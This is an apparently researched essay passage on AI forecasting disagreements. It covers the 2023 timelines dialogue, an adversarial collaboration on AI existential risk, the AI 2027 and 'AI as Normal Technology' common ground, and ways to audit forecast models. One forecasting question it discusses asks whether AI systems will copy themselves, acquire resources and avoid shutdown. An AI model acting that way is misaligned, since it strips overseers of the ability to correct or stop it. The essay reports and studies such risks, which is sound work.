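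The clearest crux was transfer learning, the ability to apply what one has learned to something new. Cotra and Kokotajlo asked Erdil to imagine an AI that trained on several kinds of video game, then became decent at a different kind within about an hour of play. Erdil said if he saw this in 2025, he would probably move substantially towards their view. Cotra also didn't expect transfer learning to improve much within a few years, but this mattered less to her forecast. She thought AI could speed up AI research without learning as flexibly as people do, if companies trained it directly on that work.

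Cotra and Kokotajlo differed more over computing power. In 2023 companies could still train much larger models by spending more on available chips. Within a few years they would need new chip factories and data centres, and growth would slow. Kokotajlo thought AI would more likely than not reach the milestone before that slowdown, while Cotra put the chance at about 25%. She said it is hard to argue about 25% versus 50% because, by her reckoning, a single bit of evidence could account for the difference. They had already noticed that they mostly agreed about which considerations mattered and disagreed about how much each one mattered. Lewis described this situation, in which there are many considerations and none is decisive.

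They also disagreed about Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you take Hofstadter's law into account. To allow for delays, Erdil would multiply a forecast, while Kokotajlo would add about three years. Kokotajlo argued that the law applies when people imagine a series of steps, not when they extend a trend. For example, nobody looks at decades of steady improvement in computer chips and assumes that the pace will now halve.

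Erdil and Kokotajlo couldn't resolve one disagreement, which was about standards of evidence. Erdil distrusts arguments for extreme conclusions, such as a thousandfold increase in humanity's energy use within 10 or 20 years, because people can tell a convincing story for either side and he doubts his ability to judge between them. Kokotajlo considered this a poor guide to the truth compared with models and debate. Neither could name an observation that would settle the disagreement. Kokotajlo wrote that he wasn't sure how to make progress on this crux, and they moved to a different question.

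Erdil thought AI might win Olympiad gold in five years, and it took about two. A later review of *AI Timelines* found that progress was substantially faster than in his median scenario, but that Kokotajlo's predictions for 2024 seemed somewhat too aggressive. The reviewer thought the remaining cruxes held up well.

The medal doesn't settle the crux about transfer learning, because an AI can get good at mathematics by training on mathematics. The crux about computing power is also still open, because Kokotajlo's four years don't end until 2027. There is some evidence about how much AI speeds up research. Kokotajlo guessed that OpenAI could go about ten times as fast if it had AI engineers who thought at ten times human speed. Cotra expected the first such systems to help much less until companies had rearranged their work around them. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about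 twice its historical rate in late 2026, mostly because of AI, which fits the gradual speedup Cotra expected. But those systems may not yet be the engineers that Kokotajlo had in mind.

Kokotajlo's distinction between stories and trends has held up so far. AI 2027 tells a step-by-step story, and events have mostly happened later than it predicted. Progress has been faster than METR's trend line predicted, so flattening that line to allow for delays would have made the forecast worse.

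## What happened when opposed AI forecasters worked together?

The 2023 timelines dialogue lasted three hours, whereas opponents in an adversarial collaboration work on a shared task for weeks or months. They plan a study together and agree beforehand which results would move each side towards the other's view. Each side also has to describe the other's view fairly, often with a neutral arbiter overseeing the process. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman introduced the term. In 2001, he and Ralph Hertwig used the method on a dispute about errors in judging probabilities, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter.

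The Forecasting Research Institute tried a version of this with AI risk in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the full account. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) is a shorter peer-reviewed article in the journal *Risk Analysis*.

### Eight weeks and little movement

Half of the 22 participants were sceptics. Nine were superforecasters, people with excellent records of forecasting a year or two ahead, and two were experts in the field. In the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, all 11 had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. The other half, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well. The institute expected them to put the risk above 10%.

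The main question was whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined this as either human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stays below one million or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year.

The participants argued on a private forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each also had a call with someone from the other group, in which the two summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

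The sceptics' median forecast of the chance of a catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Much of this small convergence had little to do with the discussion. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously that spring, after the release of GPT-4. Five sceptics raised their forecasts for reasons other than a typing error, and four lowered theirs.

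Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the gap between the two groups. The groups might not understand each other, expect different things by 2030, expect different things after 2030, or disagree about matters much broader than AI.

The evidence went against the first explanation. When the institute asked everyone for the best arguments on each side, each group's summaries of the opposing case closely matched the opposing group's own. Both groups reported, for example, that sceptics think extinction would take many unlikely steps and that killing everyone is hard. The report calls this "moderate" evidence in its summary and "strong" evidence in its conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because a person can summarise an argument without seeing why anyone finds it convincing, and some participants complained that the other group had misunderstood them.

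### What is one answer worth?

To test the second explanation, the institute and the participants collected about 250 ideas for cruxes, nearly all of them events that might happen by 2030. They turned the best into forecasting questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four. For every question, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if the event happened.

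The study then calculated the value of information, which is how much a person expects the answer to one question to change their forecast on another. In the report's example, a concerned participant gives a catastrophe a 25% chance and some event a 20% chance. Their forecast of the catastrophe will fall to 6.2% if the event happens and rise to 29.7% if it doesn't. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, these must average to the current forecast (0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%), because anyone who expects their forecast to rise on average should raise it now.

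The measure uses the logarithmic score described earlier, in which lower is better. Someone who forecasts a probability *p*, and is right about it, can expect a score of

$$S(p) = -p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

Let *c* be the chance of the event, *p*₁ the forecast if it happens and *p*₀ the forecast if it doesn't. The value of information is the expected improvement in the score:

$$\text{VOI} = S(p) - \left[c\,S(p_1)+(1-c)\,S(p_0)\right]$$

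Rosenberg and colleagues write the formula in a different but equivalent form. In the example, *S* is 0.562 for a forecast of 25%, 0.232 for 6.2% and 0.608 for 29.7%. The expected score after learning the answer is 0.2 × 0.232 + 0.8 × 0.608, or about 0.533, so the answer is worth 0.029. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would bring the score down to zero, which is worth the full 0.562. The answer is therefore worth about 5% as much as that certainty.

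That is not higher, even though the question could cut someone's forecast by three-quarters, because four times out of five the event doesn't happen. The forecast then rises from 25% to 29.7%, which is closer to even odds, so the person ends up slightly less certain than before.

The example is typical of the concerned group. When the institute selected each participant's most informative question, the median was worth 5.3% of the oracle's answer for the concerned group and 9.5% for the sceptics. These figures are probably too high, since the largest of more than 30 rough guesses is likely to be an overestimate. The highest group median for any single question resolving by 2030 was much lower, at 2.4% for the concerned group and 1.2% for the sceptics.

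Many of the questions would not have changed participants' forecasts, whatever the answer. In the replication files for the Forecasting Research Institute's study, *adversarial collab*, a participant called Eve (all the names are aliases) put the risk of catastrophe at 3%. She thought there was a 15% chance that AI would be behind most of the costliest cyberattacks by 2030 and that a cyberattack would kill or injure at least a hundred people, but her forecast would stay at 3% whether or not this happened. The median participant in each group also said that fast American economic growth by 2030, or a law requiring tests of AI systems before release, wouldn't change their forecast, although people often argue about both.

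The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Sceptics would learn most from finding that the median superforecaster in 2030 gave AI extinction at least a 5% chance. Concerned participants would learn most from finding that three of five named AI alignment researchers had halved their estimates, a result that would be uninformative to the median sceptic. These choices are reasonable, because trusted people usually change their minds for a reason. But the questions don't specify that reason, so they don't help anyone look for it now.

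Another question, whether AI would be responsible for solving one of a short list of famous mathematical problems by 2030, has already been answered, at least in substance. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 10%. Live Science (September 2026), in *Why would you ruin your career?*, reported that OpenAI's AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is on the list along with the other Millennium Prize problems. In 2023 the median sceptic had said that such a success would leave their forecast of catastrophe at 0.12%, and the median concerned participant had said 20%, the same as their forecasts at the end of the study.

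People may not react as they predict, though. Concerned participants mostly said that new AI policies would barely change their forecasts, yet three of them lowered their forecasts during the study because of policy. When the institute asked what they would think if AI caused two disasters, the second worse than the first, their median forecast was 37% after ten minutes' thought and 17% after an hour's, so they first expected the disasters to increase their worry and later expected them to reduce it.

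### Could an answer bring the two groups together?

Because a question can matter to two people without making them agree, the study's second measure is how much closer they can expect their views to be once they know the answer. The institute calculated this for all 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant.

The best question was whether METR, or a similar organisation, will find by the end of 2030 that leading AI systems can copy themselves without help, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. It was the most useful question for 49 of the pairs. The table shows the pair in the middle of the ranking.

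| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that METR finds these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Forecast of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Forecast if METR finds them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Forecast if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Rosenberg and colleagues calculate the expected gap using a probability of about 22% for the event, a compromise between Blake's and Yael's forecasts. Averaging the last two gaps with that weight gives 21.7 points. They report 21.48 because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, find that it falls by 5.35%, and reduce 22.7 by that percentage. By either method, the best question is expected to narrow the 23-point gap by only about one point.

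Blake and Yael also wouldn't meet in the middle. If METR finds the abilities, Yael becomes much more worried and Blake's view hardly changes, so the gap between them widens. It narrows only if METR doesn't find them. Yael gives a 31.5% probability that METR will find them, and at that probability the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, so she has no reason to expect convergence. The expected gap falls to 20.9 points if Blake's 15% is used instead. The predicted convergence therefore assumes that Yael overestimates how likely METR is to find these abilities.

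Other answers would widen the gap. Riley, a concerned forecaster, put the chance of a catastrophe at 30%. Riley would lower that to 15% if the named alignment researchers halved their estimates, but would raise it to 33.8% if they didn't, which Riley thinks is much more likely. Claire, a sceptic, put the chance at one in a billion and wouldn't change it in either case.

The participants also forecast whether the world economy will grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. The median concerned participant gave this a 43% chance and the median sceptic 2%, and the highest sceptic forecast was below the lowest concerned one. The participants also disagreed about what such growth would mean for the risk of catastrophe. Ten thought it would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some saw it as a sign of dangerously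 powerful AI, and others as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI. They would have to settle this causal question before they could use growth figures to resolve their other disagreements.

Expectations about the next few years explain little of the gap, at least judging by these questions. This is partly because a sceptic whose forecast is 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1% or above, so they can't expect the answer to any question to raise it much. The institute also asked about only one event at a time. A sceptic might raise their forecast much more if METR found dangerous abilities and an AI also began to improve itself without permission than if only one of these happened.

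### The same dangers in different centuries

The groups were closer on questions that covered longer periods and a wider range of outcomes. At a participant's suggestion, the institute expanded its question about extinction to include the loss of half the human population and a severe fall in people's well-being.

| When AI first causes one of these outcomes | Median concerned participant | Median sceptic |
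|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

(Medians don't have to add up, because the median person can be someone different in each row.)

Both groups also expected AI to outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics gave this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median forecast was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics, and three of the 11 sceptics said it would never happen.

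Sceptics gave several reasons for expecting such a long delay. The last few per cent of tasks may include the most important ones, as with self-driving cars. AI may need robots to gain power over physical resources, and robots may improve more slowly than software. People may decide not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The concerned group replied that AI could act through people or computer systems, and that human-level AI would quickly speed up the research needed to surpass it.

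This makes timing an important factual crux. It also connects the study to the takeoff dispute, since a strong feedback loop in AI research would make a delay of centuries unlikely. The agreement over a thousand years is less impressive, because nobody has a track record of forecasting that far ahead and a sceptic can allow a 20% chance of disaster between 2200 and 3023 without accepting any particular argument about how AI will develop.

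### Is the remaining disagreement about facts or standards?

The last explanation was that the groups hold different general views of the world. Sceptics tended to assume that large changes happen slowly, which gives people time to respond. The concerned group started from an earlier arrival of a more intelligent species, when humans spread across the world and large mammals then died out on most continents. They were also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps, while sceptics wanted to see some of the steps happen.

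A concerned participant, Teshi, noticed that the two groups multiply different probabilities. Sceptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, and the concerned list the things that must go right for it to survive. In an invented example, if extinction takes five steps with a 25% chance each, the chance of extinction is 0.1%. If survival takes five steps with a 94% chance each, the chance of survival is 73%, which leaves 27% for extinction. Both calculations are correct if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The groups disagree about which list describes the situation, and they can't settle that by multiplying.

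Some of this disagreement is factual. Historians can measure how quickly past technologies spread. Someone could also collect old arguments that relied on several untested steps and count how many proved right, but they would have to decide which arguments to include. It is just as hard to decide whether advanced AI is more like the internet or the arrival of humans. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but sceptics thought the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone, while the concerned thought it was that people would go on living safely alongside something more intelligent than themselves.

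The groups therefore disagree partly about how fast the world changes, which is mainly a factual question, although the relevant evidence may come late. They also disagree about how much an untested argument should count, which is mainly a question of standards. This second disagreement doesn't reflect different preferences about outcomes, since neither group thought extinction more acceptable than the other did.

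Rosenberg and colleagues infer that the disagreement goes beyond facts about AI, partly because discussion didn't change people's minds. That inference is weak because, as they note, reading comments and talking gave the participants little new evidence about what AI will do. Two people who disagree only about facts will also keep disagreeing without new facts.

The study also looked only for cruxes about a probability, not about what to do. One sceptic considered 1% a high risk. Another said that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". For that person, the factual disagreement that the project examined for eight weeks wasn't a crux for policy.

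### Definitions, sample and funding

Ryan Greenblatt criticised the definitions in a comment under *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, the institute's 2024 summary. His forecasts were otherwise similar to the concerned group's, but he thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general, so he found the focus on extinction potentially misleading. He also asked whether "displacing humans" includes people following the advice of AI systems that really represent their interests, or gradually becoming artificial minds themselves. Someone could give a date of 2045 or 2450 depending on whether these count.

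His first objection is a good reason to ask about more than extinction, but it doesn't account for the disagreement. The institute also asked how likely AI was to cause the deaths of more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median concerned participant said 32% and the median sceptic said 1%. The ratio between these forecasts is much smaller than for existential catastrophe, but they still differ by 31 percentage points.

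A sample of 22 is too small to rank most of the questions reliably. The institute also chose people from the two ends of the range of opinion, so the study can't show how people with moderate views would have responded. Because most sceptics were superforecasters, while the concerned group were specialists or generalists close to AI safety, the study also can't separate the effect of opinions from that of training. Within each group, people often disagreed about whether an event would be good or bad.

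Open Philanthropy, a foundation, paid for the study, and its staff suggested many of the concerned participants. The staff also recommended reading on the dangers of AI, which the institute gave only to the sceptics. The foundation's researchers were to judge the outcomes of some questions. On another, experts chosen by the concerned group would decide whether anyone had solved AI alignment in principle. The median sceptic said that a "yes" from these experts would make no difference, which may reflect distrust of the judges as much as a view about alignment.

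A more balanced design would have given both groups something to read and let them choose the judges together. But the funding is unlikely to explain the main result. Any bias in the arrangements favoured the case for concern, yet the sceptics barely changed their forecasts.

### AI 2027 meets "AI as Normal Technology"

Two years later, another group of opponents looked for near-term disagreements. In April 2025, the month AI 2027 came out, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did, because people and institutions take time to adopt new technology. That July, Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of AI 2027 and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini attended a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They spent two days looking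 for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none.

In November 2025 the two groups published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Carlini drafted. It lists 11 points of agreement. About half are forecasts or descriptions of AI, and the rest are mostly about what people should do.

The main agreement is about "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and more cheaply. Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and that it wouldn't be normal if strong AGI were built and deployed within the next decade. They disagree about whether strong AGI will arrive that soon, but by Sabien's standard, agreeing on what would follow if it did already counts as a successful double crux.

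Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, thought strong AGI would more likely than not arrive within a decade. Their median forecasts were 2030, 2033 and 2035, respectively. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. They also think nobody can build strong AGI in a laboratory by enlarging today's models, because it would have to learn from use in the real world, which takes time. Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect AI to improve much faster once it automates AI research, before most of the economy has adopted it.

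The two sides also disagree about how much benchmarks show. Both expect AI to beat human experts on most existing benchmarks soon, and both think these results overstate how useful AI is at work. Narayanan and Kapoor think the gap between benchmark results and usefulness is very large, while AI 2027 treats some benchmarks, including METR's, as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research.

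The two sides found it easier to agree on policy. Both think that nobody has solved AI alignment, that current AI systems shouldn't control critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres, and that companies should be more open about safety. Both also want governments to build up expertise, and say that rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous. These measures make sense on either forecast, so people who expect very different futures can support them. The two sides still disagree about how far to rely on each safeguard. AI 2027 predicts that other controls will fail once AI is much more capable than people, so it treats alignment as essential, while Narayanan and Kapoor have more confidence in the other controls.

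There is a middle ground between the two views on how fast AI could change things, even if the two sides' explanations of what holds AI back are hard to combine. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if strong AGI arrives and companies deploy it within a decade. A reader of the Asterisk essay described a case in between, in which AI might automate 60% or 70% of AI research while people remained essential for new ideas. Research would go faster, but the feedback loop wouldn't take off. The AI 2027 team also says in a footnote that AI might stop being a normal technology somewhat before strong AGI.

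### How the shared expectations look a year later

Much of the agreement is weaker than it sounds because the forecasters often agreed only that something was possible. They all thought AI might master nearly all current benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and none would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. People who give an event a 20% chance and a 70% chance can both agree with such a statement. The 2023 study collected numerical forecasts, which is partly why it found near-term disagreements. For example, the two groups' median forecasts that METR would find dangerous abilities by 2030 were 1% and 25%.

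The expectation about benchmarks was reasonable and may have been too cautious. METR called its own task set nearly saturated three months after the essay came out. The gap between models' performance on benchmarks and at real work has also lasted so far. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI (November 2026) found that none of six recent models met Epoch's standard for its own employees on any task taken from its work.

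Other shared expectations have held up poorly. The authors predicted that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to "independently discover new science". Less than a year after that prediction, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem after working on it for 88 hours. It is debatable whether mathematics is science and how independent the agents were, but their result is much closer to independent discovery than any of the authors seem to have expected by 2026.

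Both sides also agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though this was only barely true for the AI 2027 side. Since then, Kokotajlo and Lifland have come to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. That is a narrower milestone than strong AGI, but they think strong AGI would quickly follow, so the AI 2027 side has probably moved away from the agreement.

It is harder to check the claim that automating parts of AI research would speed up progress, "but not dramatically so". METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate could support or contradict the claim, because "dramatically" was left undefined. A numerical threshold would have made the estimate a test of the two views.

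The authors wrote that they were still working together on measures to show early which of the two futures is coming, but the essay doesn't propose any. In the comments, a reader asked what evidence from the next two or three years would most change each side's mind. Participants in the 2023 study were asked the same question in numerical form.

### When opponents can run an experiment

The two sides of an adversarial collaboration in science can often produce new evidence within months, an advantage that AI forecasters usually lack. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues report a recent example in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (2026). Psychologists disagreed about why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. One question was whether viewers overestimate it even more when the faces belong to a group that is also a minority where the viewers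 live.

Language models extracted the competing claims from the two sides' writing, identified the central disagreements and suggested experiments. The researchers improved the designs and ran two preregistered experiments. People overestimated more when the minority in the display was also a minority in their community. After seeing the results, the two sides were closer in their confidence about the main hypotheses.

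The language models may have made this quicker or helped it seem fair, but Mellers and colleagues didn't compare their method with an ordinary adversarial collaboration. The new data are the more obvious reason the two sides converged. The AI forecasters had skilled moderators and plenty of time, but most of the answers they wanted wouldn't be available until 2030.

People seldom give up their theories, even when they have data. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such projects. About 34% reported a change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Some in the last group said they had learned when each side's theory holds. By that measure, the 2023 study also achieved something, because it showed that the two groups differ more over when AI becomes dangerous than over whether it ever will.

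Insisting on a shared test also has a drawback. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a paper from a collaboration between supporters of rival theories of consciousness, warns that a test on which every theory makes a prediction may concern only a side issue. Some theories need extra assumptions to predict anything about it, so their supporters can blame those assumptions if the prediction fails. Cruxes that resolve by 2030 have the same weakness. Forecasters can check them soon, but a sceptic whose doubts are about what AI will do in 2090 can be wrong about nearly all of them and still have good reason to keep a low forecast.

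## How can a critic find which assumption drives a forecast?

Participants in the 2023 study had to estimate how far each answer would move their forecasts. When a model's code is public, a critic can measure an assumption's effect by changing it and rerunning the program, without needing an opponent's help or waiting until 2030. The result shows how much the assumption affects the date the model forecasts, but not whether the assumption is true.

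### Seven steps

The AI 2027 timelines dispute suggests an order of work:

1. Run the published program with the published inputs and check that it gives the published dates.
2. Compare the code with the write-up.
3. Correct the errors one at a time, and record how far each correction moves the date.
4. Vary each input across the range that the forecasters consider plausible.
5. Run the model backwards and compare it with the past.
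6. Swap in the other side's assumptions, separately and then together.
7. List what still divides the two sides.

The first step can go wrong because models change. titotal had written most of his critique when Lifland released an updated model, so he linked to an archived copy of the write-up he had used. He also worked mostly with the median of each input, and warned that this only approximates the program's median. Many of the inputs have ranges that stretch much further above the median than below it. When a model adds up several such inputs, the median of the total is larger than the sum of their medians.

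The critic can make mistakes too. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Mowshowitz praised titotal for letting the forecasters check a draft, sharing the code for his graphs and warning readers to expect errors. Lifland checked the draft, but the published critique still contained titotal's mistaken claim about the RE-Bench dates.

Correcting errors one at a time matters because one error can hide another problem, as the faulty research speed-up hid the steady curve's poor fit to the past. The AI Futures Project fixed the speed-up first, before making the other changes, so readers know that this fix accounts for nine of the 27 months by which the forecast moved.

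For the fourth step, Lifland and Jurkovic published the ranges a critic needs. The following figures assume steady growth from a 15-minute horizon to Jurkovic's threshold, with no speed-up of research by AI. If the doubling time is anywhere in their 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months, the superhuman coder arrives after 25 to 90 months. If the doubling time stays at 4.5 months and the threshold is anywhere in Jurkovic's range of 16 to 4,000 hours, the wait is 27 to 63 months. The starting horizon had no range, but using the 30 minutes that the website's graph wrongly showed would bring the date forward by one doubling, or 4.5 months. The doubling time matters most of these three inputs, though a critic who made up the ranges could make any of them look decisive.

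### What is the threshold worth?

The two forecasters disagreed about the horizon a superhuman coder needs, so their inputs can illustrate the sixth step. Jurkovic's threshold of 1.5 months of work is about 250 hours, or 10 doublings from 15 minutes. Lifland's threshold of 10 years is about 20,000 hours, or 16.3 doublings. The table shows how long it takes to reach each threshold, again without research speed-ups.

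| | Jurkovic's threshold | Lifland's threshold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes 4.5 months | 45 months | 73 months | 28 months |
| Each doubling is 10% shorter than the last | 29 months | 37 months | 8 months |

The disagreement over the threshold moves the forecast date by 28 months with steady growth, but by only 8 months on the superexponential curve. Lifland's threshold takes 6.3 more doublings to reach than Jurkovic's. Each of these takes 4.5 months with steady growth, but on the superexponential curve they come late, when a doubling takes between about 0.8 and 1.6 months. Even requiring an infinite horizon would add only 16 months to Jurkovic's date on that curve.

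Whether the choice of threshold matters can depend on how a person expects growth to proceed. Suppose Mara and Joel want to know whether a superhuman coder will arrive before 2030. If growth is steady, Jurkovic's threshold gives the end of 2028 and Lifland's gives the spring of 2031, so they need to settle which threshold is right. If growth is superexponential, both thresholds give a date before 2030, so the choice doesn't affect their answer.

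A critic should also check that the two numbers measure the same thing. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about six months on real work tasks, timed with the best people. He raised this to 10 years to allow for METR's tasks and its way of timing people. Six months is only two doublings above Jurkovic's figure, and those doublings take nine months if growth is steady. If Jurkovic was thinking of real work and made no such adjustment, only nine of the 28 months come from different beliefs about what the job requires, and the other 19 come from measuring the horizon differently.

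### When the order changes the answer

The earliest date in the table is 29 months and the latest is 73. Two assumptions, the threshold and the curve, produce this 44-month gap, and a critic can correctly divide it between them in two ways, depending on which is changed first. If the critic changes the threshold first, the date moves by 8 months, and changing the curve then moves it by another 36, so the curve seems to matter more than four times as much. If the critic changes the curve first, the date moves by 16 months, and changing the threshold then moves it by another 28, so the threshold seems to matter more.

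The usual remedy is to average each assumption's contribution over all possible orders. The threshold gets (8 + 28)/2 = 18 months and the curve gets (36 + 16)/2 = 26, for a total of 44 months. This average is called the Shapley value, and game theorists devised it to divide a joint gain fairly among the people who produced it. Ten disputed assumptions have more than 3.6 million possible orders but only 1,024 combinations of settings, so a computer can run a small model with every combination.

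The average divides a gap fairly, but it doesn't show how much a particular person would gain by settling one of the questions. With two assumptions, it treats the two curves as equally likely. Lifland now puts about 90% weight on superexponential growth. For someone with his view, the threshold accounts for about 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 28 = 10 months of the gap rather than 18.

### Defensible choices in other sciences

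A critic can swap only the assumptions they notice, and work in other fields suggests that many choices that change a result go unnoticed. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same records and asked whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The teams' estimates ranged from an odds ratio of 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31, where 1 means no difference. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine didn't. The teams used 21 combinations of additional variables, such as a player's position or age. Their expertise, prior beliefs and ratings of each other's methods didn't explain the spread in estimates.

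Part of the spread probably arose because many of the teams were answering different questions, as people who give dates for "AGI" often do. Some teams measured the raw difference in red cards, while others tried to isolate discrimination by allowing for differences between the players. When two sociologists later chose the question about discrimination and ran 486 reasonable versions of the analysis, every odds ratio was above 1, and the standard deviation was 0.06, down from 0.45.

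A precise question doesn't remove all the variation, though. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), AI systems received the same data, the same hypothesis and a definition of the exact quantity to estimate, but still chose different variables and statistical methods.

A single researcher can run every reasonable version of an analysis instead of recruiting many teams, a method Steegen et al. (2016) proposed and called multiverse analysis. Their example is a study that reported that single women were less religious when they were most fertile, while women in relationships were more religious. To repeat the analysis, a researcher has to decide which days count as fertile, how to estimate the date of the next period, who counts as single, and whether to leave out women with irregular cycles or uncertain dates. Steegen et al. took the options for these decisions, where they could, from earlier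 papers by the group that ran the study. This gave 120 consistent combinations for the first of the study's two samples, and only seven of them produced a significant result.

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, have made such checks much easier. They first gave 150 AI agents six questions about trading in an American share fund. When the agents estimated the yearly trend in trading volume, the middle half of their answers spanned 10.7 percentage points. One choice, whether to count volume in dollars or in shares, explained 95% of the variance. Among agents that made the same choice, the middle half spanned at most 0.25 points. The best result a critic can hope for is to find one choice that explains nearly all of a disagreement, and here that choice was largely about how to define volume.

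Gao and Xiao then built a system that lists the choices in a published paper, discards the invalid ones and runs the analysis with the rest. They tried it on ten papers from a management journal, at a cost of tens of dollars each. For two of them, no valid version of the analysis kept the published result statistically significant. The papers mostly didn't mention the choices most able to overturn their conclusions.

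The AI 2027 inputs make a small multiverse of 12 dates, one for each combination of three doubling times (2.5, 4.5 and 9 months), two curves and two thresholds. The dates run from the summer of 2026, which has already proved wrong, to 2037. Four of the 12 fall before the end of 2027, but that doesn't make the chance one in three, because 2.5 and 9 months are the ends of the forecasters' range and deserve less weight than 4.5. A multiverse shows which choices change the date, but turning it into a forecast requires judging how likely each choice is to be right.

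It can also leave out the choice that matters. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that when Bertran and colleagues sorted AI analysts' decisions using a fixed list, about a third of 1,120 items didn't fit, and at least one decision missing from the list changed a conclusion. Including every alternative doesn't solve the problem. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) warns that a large number of poorly justified alternatives can hide a real effect. Running more alternatives also gives researchers more chances to pick the result they wanted. A critic of a forecast should therefore publish the list of alternatives before running them, and ask the forecasters which ones they consider unreasonable.

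### Who will do the checking?

This work takes time, and people have tried several ways to get someone to do it. The AI Futures Project offered bounties and paid titotal and Peter Johnson $500 each. A bounty is quick, is open to strangers and rewards tedious work that few people would do for nothing. But the forecasters decide which criticisms deserve the money, and it is easier to claim a reward for a bug than for a doubtful judgement. In 2022 the Future Fund, a charitable fund that has since closed, tried to get around the second problem. It offered $200,000 for the canonical critique of its views on AI, even if the critique didn't change them, but the fund still decided which critique qualified.

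Also, the money probably didn't attract titotal. He writes that he was happy to ignore AI 2027 and wait for it to fail, but it kept spreading and a video about it got millions of views. Mowshowitz concluded, "You want peer review? Earn it with views." That worked for AI 2027, but an obscure model that a government relies on may never attract a critic like titotal.

Bets are another way to engage critics. The AI Futures Project lists several in *AI 2027 media reactions criticism* and complains that most of the bets people offered came down to whether there would be an intelligence explosion in 2027 or 2028. A bet like that tests the whole forecast at once, so the result won't show which assumption was wrong.

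Reviews are more useful when invited reviewers put a number on each premise, because anyone can then compare two reviewers premise by premise and see where they disagree. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith split the argument for an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. For example, he gave a 65% chance that it would become possible and affordable to build the relevant kind of AI, and a 40% chance that making such systems safe would be much harder than making unsafe ones that people would still want to use. He multiplied his six numbers to get about 5%. Reviewers gave their own numbers, and their overall estimates ranged from far below 1% to more than 75%.

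Because Carlsmith's premises multiply, the order of swapping matters less than it did for the threshold. Raising one premise from 40% to 80% doubles the final probability, whatever the other numbers are. The change in percentage points does depend on the others, since doubling could take the result from 5% to 10% or from 20% to 40%. A weakness of the method is that reviewers who think the argument has the wrong structure can't express this by changing the numbers. The economist Robin Hanson made that kind of objection in his review of a different framework, by Tom Davidson, which he worried left out too many important details.

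An interactive model lets readers who can't program try their own assumptions. Vasco Grilo, for example, entered a steady trend into the AI Futures Model and got a date of 2042. This quickly turns a vague complaint into a disagreement about one setting. But readers can change only the settings that the designers provide, and they tend to trust the rest. Moving the other sliders in Davidson's interactive takeoff model, for instance, wouldn't have revealed that its growth rate for effective compute was far too low.

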